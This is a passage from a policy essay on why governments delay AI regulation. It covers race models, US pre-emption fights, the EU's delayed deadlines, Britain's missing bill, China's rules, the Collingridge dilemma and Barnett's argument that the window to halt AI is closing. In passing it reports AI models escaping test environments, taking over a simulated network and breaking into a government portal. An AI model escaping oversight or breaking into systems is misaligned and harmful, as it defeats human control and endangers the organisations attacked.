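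A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are competing, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. Cutting safety a little would raise a team's chance of winning, but not by enough to make up for the added danger if it won. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a weak team knows it must take more risk to win. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42%. The stronger team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *e*, so with a lead of 0.3 it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival would do better by cutting safety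 enough to overtake it.

Openness is sometimes safer than secrecy in the model. If enmity falls to 0.5 and *μ* to 1, the risk is still zero when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but it is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which reduces the danger by reducing enmity.

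The players in this model are development teams, so applying it to governments takes some care. Still, a president who learns that Chinese developers are three months behind might become less willing to regulate than one who had no idea. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, which real governments don't know. Evidence that a country's own AI models escape from their test environments should make regulation look more attractive, while evidence that a rival is catching up may make it look less attractive. A single test result can have both effects. When the British institute showed that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, some officials probably saw a danger to control, while others saw a weapon to get before their rivals did.

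### American attempts to stop state laws

Fear of China appears most often in the American argument over *pre-emption*, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI rules to a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, argued that America would beat China by out-innovating it and that burdensome regulation would hinder this. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Still, the moratorium failed in a Republican Senate even though its sponsors had defended it as necessary for winning the race with China.

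President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he said American companies were in a race with adversaries and could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state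 law.

The pressure may have had some effect anyway. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

Proposals in Congress have become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which they introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states for three years from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes an objection from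 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, that "three years is a lifetime in AI." On 19 November Trahan proposed that state laws stricter than the federal one should survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues.

Governors of both parties have also asked Congress to let states keep authority over consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). So after 18 months of federal effort, no general statute overrides state AI laws, and the leading bill would protect the strictest of them.

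The president has not changed his position. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and winning the race against China remains one of his top priorities, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The Associated Press adds that he also sees the industry as a driver of the stock market, which would give him a reason to protect AI companies even if China had no AI companies.

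### The European Union's later deadlines

The AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers originally had to comply by August 2026, or by August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the first deadline by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by a year, to August 2028.

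When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, its most specific reason was that the technical standards were late. Companies would have had to obey the law before anyone had agreed how they could show that they did. This is a reasonable version of the fear of bad rules. But the Commission also presented the Omnibus as a way to make Europe more competitive. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said that layers of rigid rules often held European companies back. Earlier that year, more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank whose 2024 report on competitiveness was very influential in Brussels, wanted to pause the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

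The Omnibus left alone the main duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them in August 2026 as planned. The rules it delayed affect far more European firms, which sell or use AI for ordinary purposes. Concern about business costs and slow adoption therefore explains the delay better than fear of losing a race to build the most powerful AI, since the duties left in place apply to the companies in that race. More cynically, the EU may have kept those duties because most of the leading general-purpose models are American and Europe has few frontier developers of its own to protect.

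### Britain's missing AI bill

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Ministers planned a short bill that would have made developers submit models for government testing. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and because they worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They seem to have been more afraid of losing investment, and perhaps American goodwill, than of falling behind in developing AI.

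By October 2026 the official reason for not legislating had changed. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

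John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but probably commits no crime. The argument also doesn't apply to models that people build abroad and use in Britain. If Narayan were right, Britain would already have accepted falling behind in building frontier models, so fear of doing so could hardly have been stopping him.

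A few days later he promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found no new power, timetable or duty on developers in the government's plans.

The government then added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which MPs have since debated. Commentators describe the clause very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it gives the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and warns that such friction could make Britain lose access to the best models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the bill does little to address the problem.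 He says the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that the minister could not immediately give MPs an example. Miller works at a company that monitors its own AI agents, and he wants businesses to do more of this.

On 18 November 2026 a Commons committee called for a full AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He read them part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which had found evidence that developers' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up progress (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (10 Downing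 Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The G20 summit is in November 2027. By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced Labour's promised bill on frontier developers.

A government in a stag hunt has good reason to seek an international agreement, because doing so makes other governments more likely to regulate too. But it can also use the negotiations as a reason to do nothing at home until the others agree. The Commons committee anticipated this and insisted that negotiations must not delay domestic safeguards (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

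### Other explanations for delay

Companies spend a lot of money trying to influence these decisions. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024 for lobbying on all subjects, not only AI. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that the technology industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. AI investors and executives also put money into American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

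These figures measure lobbying effort and don't show whether it succeeded. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Lobbying is also hard to separate from fear, because lobbyists often work by making lawmakers afraid. For example, a lawmaker might fear losing the $600 billion or so that the CCIA's chief economist estimated the federal government would save by 2035 if it overrode state AI laws. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which Broadband Breakfast points out is the association's own assumption.

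Lobbying played a clearer part in the sale of chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. That same month, Trump cited the race with foreign adversaries as a reason to attack state AI laws. A government that feared losing to China most would surely have hesitated to sell it advanced chips. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the two decisions don't flatly contradict each other, but both suited American technology companies.

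Ideology may explain more of the delay than either fear or money. NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills on AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15% of either party took the opposite view. The sorting was subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after the reporter asked members whether they agreed with their labels. Even so, the division is large, and it is fairly new. In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. Representative Tom McClintock, a Republican, said of AI that "the less government is involved in this, the better", which is a reason to oppose regulation whether or not the US is competing with China.

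Congress also fails to pass laws that most of its members might accept. Members have not agreed whether to override state rules or which committees should handle AI. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In Britain, a simpler explanation is that AI was a low priority. It seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July 2026, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter from the AI Security Institute then changed his mind. No rival country had become less threatening by then, so inattention explains his first few months better than fear does.

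Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. A lawmaker who opposes regulation because he fears falling behind China should object less if China accepts similar limits, or if a rule hardly slows development, as with incident reporting. A lawmaker who opposes regulation in general would object in both cases. Records of meetings and early drafts could show whether officials changed a rule after a company asked them to, and what reasons they gave in private. If the problem is deadlock, bills with majority support should still fail over procedure or who gets the credit.

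The next Congress will partly test whether party division or fear of falling behind China has done more to delay regulation, because party control changes in January 2027 and China's position does not. If bills that stalled under Republican leaders pass both chambers quickly, party division was probably the larger obstacle. A presidential veto would then show that the administration still objected, but not why.

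On present evidence, premise 4 is true of some policymakers but badly incomplete as a general account. The White House and congressional Republicans prominently cite fear of falling behind China as a reason to delay regulation. Officials in Brussels and London have worried more about business costs, investment and relations with Washington.

### What regulation has cost

Whether fear of falling behind is a good reason to delay regulation depends partly on whether regulation makes countries fall behind. The most direct evidence concerns access to AI models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to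 regulation, mostly data protection law and especially its rules on training models with personal data.

Late access to AI models has been a real but modest problem in Britain and the EU. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a standard index of capabilities. The EU waited once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came to the Claude web app there 71 days late, although European developers could build on the model from the first day. Meta accounted for an unusually large share of the problem, having delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU. Delays have become less common over time, and between January and May 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market.

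GovAI finds no strong evidence that the AI Act has delayed any release. However, the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. GovAI inferred companies' reasons for delays from public sources, and its report has not been peer-reviewed. It also notes that US export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models in 2026, and suggests that US security policy may now limit Europeans' access to models more than their own rules do. A European government that declined to regulate AI in order to keep that access could therefore lose it anyway.

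Late releases are only one way regulation can affect competitiveness, and other research on data protection finds larger effects. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation drove out about a third of the apps available in Google's app store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but regulating technology does have drawbacks. It is much less clear that regulation explains why Europe has so few frontier AI developers. Before the AI Act existed, European investors already had less money to spend, energy cost more and national markets were fragmented.

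American states are a useful test of the fear that companies will leave, because moving between states is easier than moving abroad. By the CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. California, which has the most to lose, passed its frontier-model law that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters there. California's experience is weak evidence about stricter rules, since its law mainly requires disclosure, but it does show that a government can regulate companies its economy depends on without driving them out.

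Large markets also have more leverage over developers. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, considers whether Europe could use trade and the "gravitational pull" of its market to influence how developers release open models. A company that would ignore a small country's rules may well accept the EU's to keep its customers there. The EU's payoff for regulating alone is therefore probably well above 0, while a smaller country such as Britain has more reason to want others to regulate too.

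Safeguards might even speed up AI adoption. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent break-ins by AI agents have damaged that trust. The argument is plausible for hospitals and banks, which have a lot to lose if a system goes wrong, but less convincing for consumers, who often use products they do not much trust. Drawing on OECD estimates, the committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this figure does not measure how much safeguards would contribute.

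### China's rules and the September dialogue

China has had binding rules on AI for years, although the American version of the fear often assumes that it will not regulate. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content. If a service could influence public opinion, they must also put it through a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated material. American federal law has no comparable requirements, and Chinese companies have continued to release strong models under theirs.

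This does not show that China would accept limits on frontier development. Its rules mainly protect the state's control over what people read and see, and the 2023 measures exempt systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so a Chinese developer could obey all the rules and still race. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) judges that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, American leaders who refuse to regulate because they assume China is racing could start the race they fear. In the stag hunt, a government that wrongly puts *p* at 20% will abstain, which gives the other government good reason to abstain too.

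In September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither accepted a binding limit on development. Such talks could help if each side is willing to regulate but doubts that the other is. But as the economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990, promises may prove little even in a stag hunt. A government that intends to abstain still gets a payoff of 2 rather than 1 if it persuades the other to regulate. It would therefore make the same promises as an honest government, so each side needs a way to check what the other does.

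The channel for reporting incidents may prove more useful than the promises. If each government learns how often the other's systems escape control, both get evidence about the dangers of AI without learning exactly who is ahead. Such evidence is the kind most likely to make racing look like a mistake. But an incident report can also reveal how capable the escaped system was, and neither government can easily tell what the other has left out of its reports.

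## What waiting for better evidence costs

Premise 5 is that postponed rules become harder to impose. Even if that is true, a government that waits should learn more about what it is regulating.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, argued that people can most easily change a technology while it is new, but at that stage they know too little about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This problem is known as the *Collingridge dilemma*.

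The power problem arises partly because companies defend their profits, but Collingridge also attributed it to what he called entrenchment. Other technologies and habits adjust to a new technology until changing it means changing them too. A hospital that has dismissed its typists because a model writes its letters cannot easily give up the model, even if a regulator finds a serious fault in it.

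Collingridge thought control was still possible. He recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. AI data centres have all four features. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still switch it off for every customer at once, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

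Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The distinction is hard to apply to AI. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026, so it is late to decide whether the public should have chatbots, but it may still be early to decide how far companies should let AI agents do AI research.

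The history of other technologies suggests that the dilemma is real but that governments often cope with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews about forty years of regulation and finds that pollution rules usually came late and then caught up. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone cleaned them up. By one estimate Parson cites, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after the government tightened its controls. Few technologies have been more entrenched than coal power, so this is good evidence that a late rule can still achieve a lot. The harm from acting late also includes those 13,200 deaths. Parson adds that catching up counts as success only if the damage builds up gradually, without a sudden, irreversible collapse.

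Regulators have also done fairly well with dangers they understood poorly when only a few organisations could cause them. Parson's examples include nuclear reactors and early gene-splicing research. He puts AI among the harder cases because the term refers to so many things that a rule on "AI" may easily cover too much or too little. Frontier development is a narrower target, and so far only a few companies do it.

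### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

The *pacing problem* is that legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) attributes it partly to lobbying, developers' superior knowledge, and the difficulty of anticipating a technology's effects before they become hard to change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) argues that it compounds the Collingridge dilemma, but either problem can exist without the other. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would still face the dilemma if nobody knew what the law should say.

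Legislatures can act quickly after a crisis. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI disaster might produce a law just as quickly, but that law would come too late to prevent the disaster, and frightened legislators may write a worse law than they would have written calmly.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI science that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, describes an *evidence dilemma* in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also said that a sudden leap in capabilities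 could make a risk impossible to reduce. Collingridge thought late control was difficult because society had adapted to the technology, but in the evidence dilemma harm may occur before policymakers act, even from a model that nobody depends on.

Waiting produces better evidence only if somebody collects it. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models reliably before release has become harder, and that policymakers have little information about how developers test and monitor their systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends mechanisms that regularly generate evidence about the most capable models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the first AI rules should mainly help people identify and study risks, rather than try to get every restriction right.

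*Pitfalls* also points out that early research on the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. It could act that early because chemists had worked out how the gases would destroy ozone. Nobody understands nearly as well how an AI catastrophe would happen, so the precedent gives less support for acting on a general worry about AI.

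### A model of acting now or waiting

Suppose a new kind of AI system has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and a rule against it would cause a loss of 10 units. If the government acts now, it writes the rule without good evidence, and the rule prevents the harm with probability *r* if the danger is real. The expected loss is the loss from the rule plus the expected harm it fails to prevent, or 10 + 20(1 − *r*).

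If the government waits, it imposes a rule only if the danger proves real. This happens 20% of the time, so the rule costs 2 on average. The late rule prevents the harm with probability *q*, so the expected loss is 2 + 20(1 − *q*). Waiting is better whenever *q* is greater than *r* − 0.4. It can be better even if a late rule is less likely to work than an early one, because the government usually avoids the cost of a rule it did not need.

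For example, if *r* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, acting now costs 18 on average and waiting costs 12. If *r* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.3, acting now costs 12 and waiting costs 16.

The information problem makes *r* low, because a government that does not understand a danger may regulate the wrong systems. The power problem makes *q* low, because by the time the government acts, users may depend on the technology, and its makers may be able to block the rule. Much of the dispute about timing is about these two numbers. Two people could agree on how likely and how bad the harm is, and on a rule's downsides, and still disagree about whether to act because they estimate *r* and *q* differently.

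The result also depends on the size of the harm and the cost of the rule. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting is better only when *q* is greater than *r* − 0.04. The same threshold applies if the harm stays at 100 but the rule costs 1 instead of 10. When the harm could be catastrophic or the rule costs very little, waiting makes sense only if the late rule would work nearly as well as the early one.

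*q* is easy to overestimate because several things have to go right. Suppose the government has an 80% chance of noticing the danger in time, then a 70% chance of passing a rule before the harm happens, and the rule has an 80% chance of working. Then *q* is about 0.45. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which would be a reason to lower the first figure.

The model leaves out a lot. A late rule may cost more than 10, because companies will have invested on the assumption that it would never come. An early rule may produce the evidence that a later one needs. The government can also impose only part of a rule, or impose all of it and repeal it if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

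Suppose half the cost of the early rule comes before the government learns whether the danger is real and half comes afterwards, and that the government repeals the rule if there is no danger. The expected cost of the rule then drops from 10 to 6, and waiting is better only if *q* is greater than *r* − 0.2. Being able to repeal the rule halves the advantage of waiting. In gene-splicing research, for example, scientists paused some experiments in 1974, and the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

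### Five years for the AI Act

Suppose a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law, and the best models can do one-hour tasks when drafting starts. If time horizons double every seven months, roughly the average METR found for 2019 to 2025, the best models will be able to do tasks of about six hours by the time the law passes. If time horizons double every four months, the best models will be able to do tasks of about 23 hours, although METR's current tests cannot reliably measure time horizons that long.

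This does not make every law obsolete. A duty to report break-ins needs no revision when models get better at breaking in, but a list of dangerous models would need revising, and so might a rule based on how much computing power a developer used in training.

The European Union took much longer than 18 months. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Over those five years and three months, horizons doubling every seven months would have grown more than 500-fold.

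Negotiation took only half of that time. The Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, after 32 months. The law entered into force about eight months later. The duties on general-purpose models took another year to apply, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year after that. Companies and regulators needed some of this second half to prepare, but a legislature worried about the pace of AI could shorten it without debating the law any less.

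The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on others and left most alone. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it did not fit the scheme. Member states began drafting provisions for general-purpose systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 the Parliament added duties for providers of the underlying models. The final law has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data used to train its models. Providers must also document their models, except for free and open-source ones that pose no "systemic risk". If a model poses such a risk, its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice published in 2025 explains how to do most of this.

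*The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025), which is mainly about quantum technology, criticises the Act for assuming that regulators can define risks in advance. The missing chapter is good evidence for this criticism. In the model's terms, the 2021 text had a low *r* for the systems that turned out to matter most.

But the EU could fix the text fairly quickly because the bill was already under negotiation. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT before proposing anything, and then taken just as long, its powers over these models would have begun in about 2028. Enow also argues that the long debate helped lawmakers address bias and accountability, which a hastier government might have missed.

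The Act has been fairly easy to amend since then. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later. This suggests changing an existing law can be much faster than writing a new one. It is weaker evidence that a law can be tightened quickly, since the Omnibus mostly gave companies more time, which they had little reason to resist.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

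Barnett (2026) makes the most detailed recent argument for premise 5 in *The Closing Window*, published in August. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He examines whether governments could still stop frontier development if they later decided they had to.

He imagines an international agreement that bans training above a certain amount of computing power. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and check that their rivals were doing the same. He identifies 15 developments that would make such an agreement much harder or impossible. He rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. These ratings are his own judgement, and the paper relies on other people's data.

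| Development | Barnett's rating | How strong the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips spread until governments cannot track them | Difficult to reverse | Smuggling is real and smaller countries are buying more chips, but most computing power is still in a few large data centres |
| Many more factories make advanced chips | Difficult to reverse | Weak, since a handful of plants still make nearly all of them |
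| Developers train models across many small sites | Difficult to reverse | Companies and small groups publish working methods, but nobody has shown that a dangerous model could come from unmonitored sites |
| Better algorithms make training cheaper | Almost impossible to reverse | Strong on the trend, very uncertain on the rate |
| A dangerous model becomes public or gets stolen | Almost impossible to reverse | Strong on how easily models spread, disputed on how soon a dangerous one will exist |
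| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult to reverse | Use has grown very fast, but use is not the same as dependence |
| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible | Strong on spending, weaker on results |

The best-documented problem with waiting is probably that training an AI model to a given capability takes less computing power each year. Estimates of the reduction from better algorithms range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, one chip would be enough after about ten years, and at the fast rate after less than three. Both figures assume that the trend continues until one chip is enough, and nobody knows whether it will. Still, a limit on computing power will gradually stop working unless governments keep lowering it.

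Barnett also argues convincingly that governments have much more control over a dangerous model before it is trained than afterwards. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted a model could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy, because training leaves many copies on many chips.

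It is less clear when such a model will arrive. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, help substantially to build a model that could, or do either after somebody modified it. He says existing systems do not meet this definition. But the AI Security Institute told the British prime minister in November that AI was already helping developers build their next models faster. If that counts as substantial help, part of the window has already closed. Otherwise, the definition needs a line between substantial and lesser help, which Barnett admits nobody knows how to draw.

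His evidence for the political mechanisms is weaker. He expects people who rely on AI to oppose limits on it, but his plan would let them keep using existing models, and he concedes that job losses could turn the public against AI. He also thinks major powers may refuse to let rivals inspect sensitive sites. But he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

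Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell where the points of no return are. He wants governments to require new chips to report their location, keep chip production concentrated, discourage direct sales to small buyers, fund ways to monitor chip use, and talk to China. These measures are meant to stop *q* from falling while governments wait, though none would prevent a catastrophe by itself. In the model above, spending 1 on them would be worthwhile if it raised *q* by more than 0.05.

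That is a strong argument for measures with few drawbacks, but some of these proposals might have substantial ones. Small companies that could not buy chips would have to rent them from a few cloud providers, which would give those providers more power. Uncertainty about the point of no return would also have been a reason to act in 2020, and may be one in 2030, so it does not by itself show that 2026 is the critical year.

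The argument also applies to some rules more than others. Barnett thinks slowing or redirecting AI with high confidence would require much the same monitoring as stopping it. He accepts that his measures are less relevant to governments that rely on legal liability or company reports. A government could therefore lose the ability to halt AI development but still make companies pay for the damage their products do.

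### The case for patience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against hurrying in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity and to spread about as gradually. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, and both from the slow process of changing how people and organisations work. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In areas such as medicine, safety requirements slow adoption further.

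If they are right, *q* is high for many harms. Job losses or bad medical advice would appear in some places before others, and governments could respond as they learned. Rules written now would have a low *r*, because nobody yet knows how hospitals or banks will use AI in ten years.

The evidence on how fast AI is spreading is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted it faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that in some countries over half the population uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that occasional use means little. They cite a 2024 American survey in which 40% of adults had used generative AI, but the responses implied that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures have almost certainly risen since, but the distinction between occasional and frequent use is sound, because someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes could easily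 stop.

Slow diffusion offers much less protection against harms that do not depend on wide use. Neither the model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal nor the prototype that helped attack Hugging Face had any customers. AI can also speed up AI research without spreading beyond the laboratories that build it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, for instance to find and fix security flaws before attackers do. That helps only if defenders find the flaws in time, and Services Australia did not find its flaw until OpenAI wrote to it.

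Early rules have sometimes become outdated. In 1865 Parliament required a person carrying a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle in Britain. The law made some sense for heavy steam engines that frightened horses. Parliament loosened it in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front until 1896, when Germany and France already had growing car industries.

A more recent case is the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Storage was expensive then, and people normally downloaded their email, so Congress treated messages left on a company's server for more than 180 days as nearly abandoned and let investigators get them without a warrant. Within twenty years people were keeping all their email on such servers. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant, but the bill died in the Senate. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) likewise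 mentions early attempts at online regulation that went too far.

These examples show that laws, like technologies, become entrenched. A bad early rule may do far more harm than the model's figure of 10 implies, because it stays in force after everyone can see that it is wrong. But both laws lasted so long partly because only the legislature could change them, so they are not a reason to avoid early rules altogether. Parson recommends rules that a competent agency can tighten or loosen as it learns. He concedes that this would shift some power from elected bodies to experts, so it would need checks that keep delegation democratic. An expiry date is a simpler safeguard, although a deadlocked legislature might let a good rule lapse.

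Premise 5 is therefore true of some rules and doubtful for others. It is probably true of limits on training and on releasing model weights, because falling training costs and the copying of models are so hard to reverse. Rules on how employers, hospitals or banks use AI may become more expensive to impose, but the history of pollution control suggests that a determined government could still impose them in 2030. For liability and incident reporting, there is little evidence that a few years' delay makes rules much harder to pass, although people would suffer avoidable harm in the meantime.

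Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce their uncertainty while the evidence comes in, through incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research on how people actually use AI. Barnett also asks for mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection, although he expects a far more dangerous future. They disagree about controlling who may have the technology. Barnett wants to keep chips in a few places where governments can watch them, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if one of them failed.

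## Rules that require little knowledge of capabilities

Governments control many things that lawmakers understand poorly. A court can make a company pay for poisoning a river without knowing how its factory works, and legislators can require companies to report spills without knowing any chemistry. If rules like these work for AI, lawmakers' ignorance matters much less than premise 1 implies, which is that a government must know roughly what AI systems can do to steer them.

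Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the best-informed members of Congress on AI, seems to take this view. He studied AI at UCLA and earned a master's degree there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Yet the FRONTIER Act, his bill with Representative Lori Trahan, does not specify which tests a model must pass. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification of AI, praises the bill for setting a single standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and licensing competing organisations to work out how to assess whether it is met.

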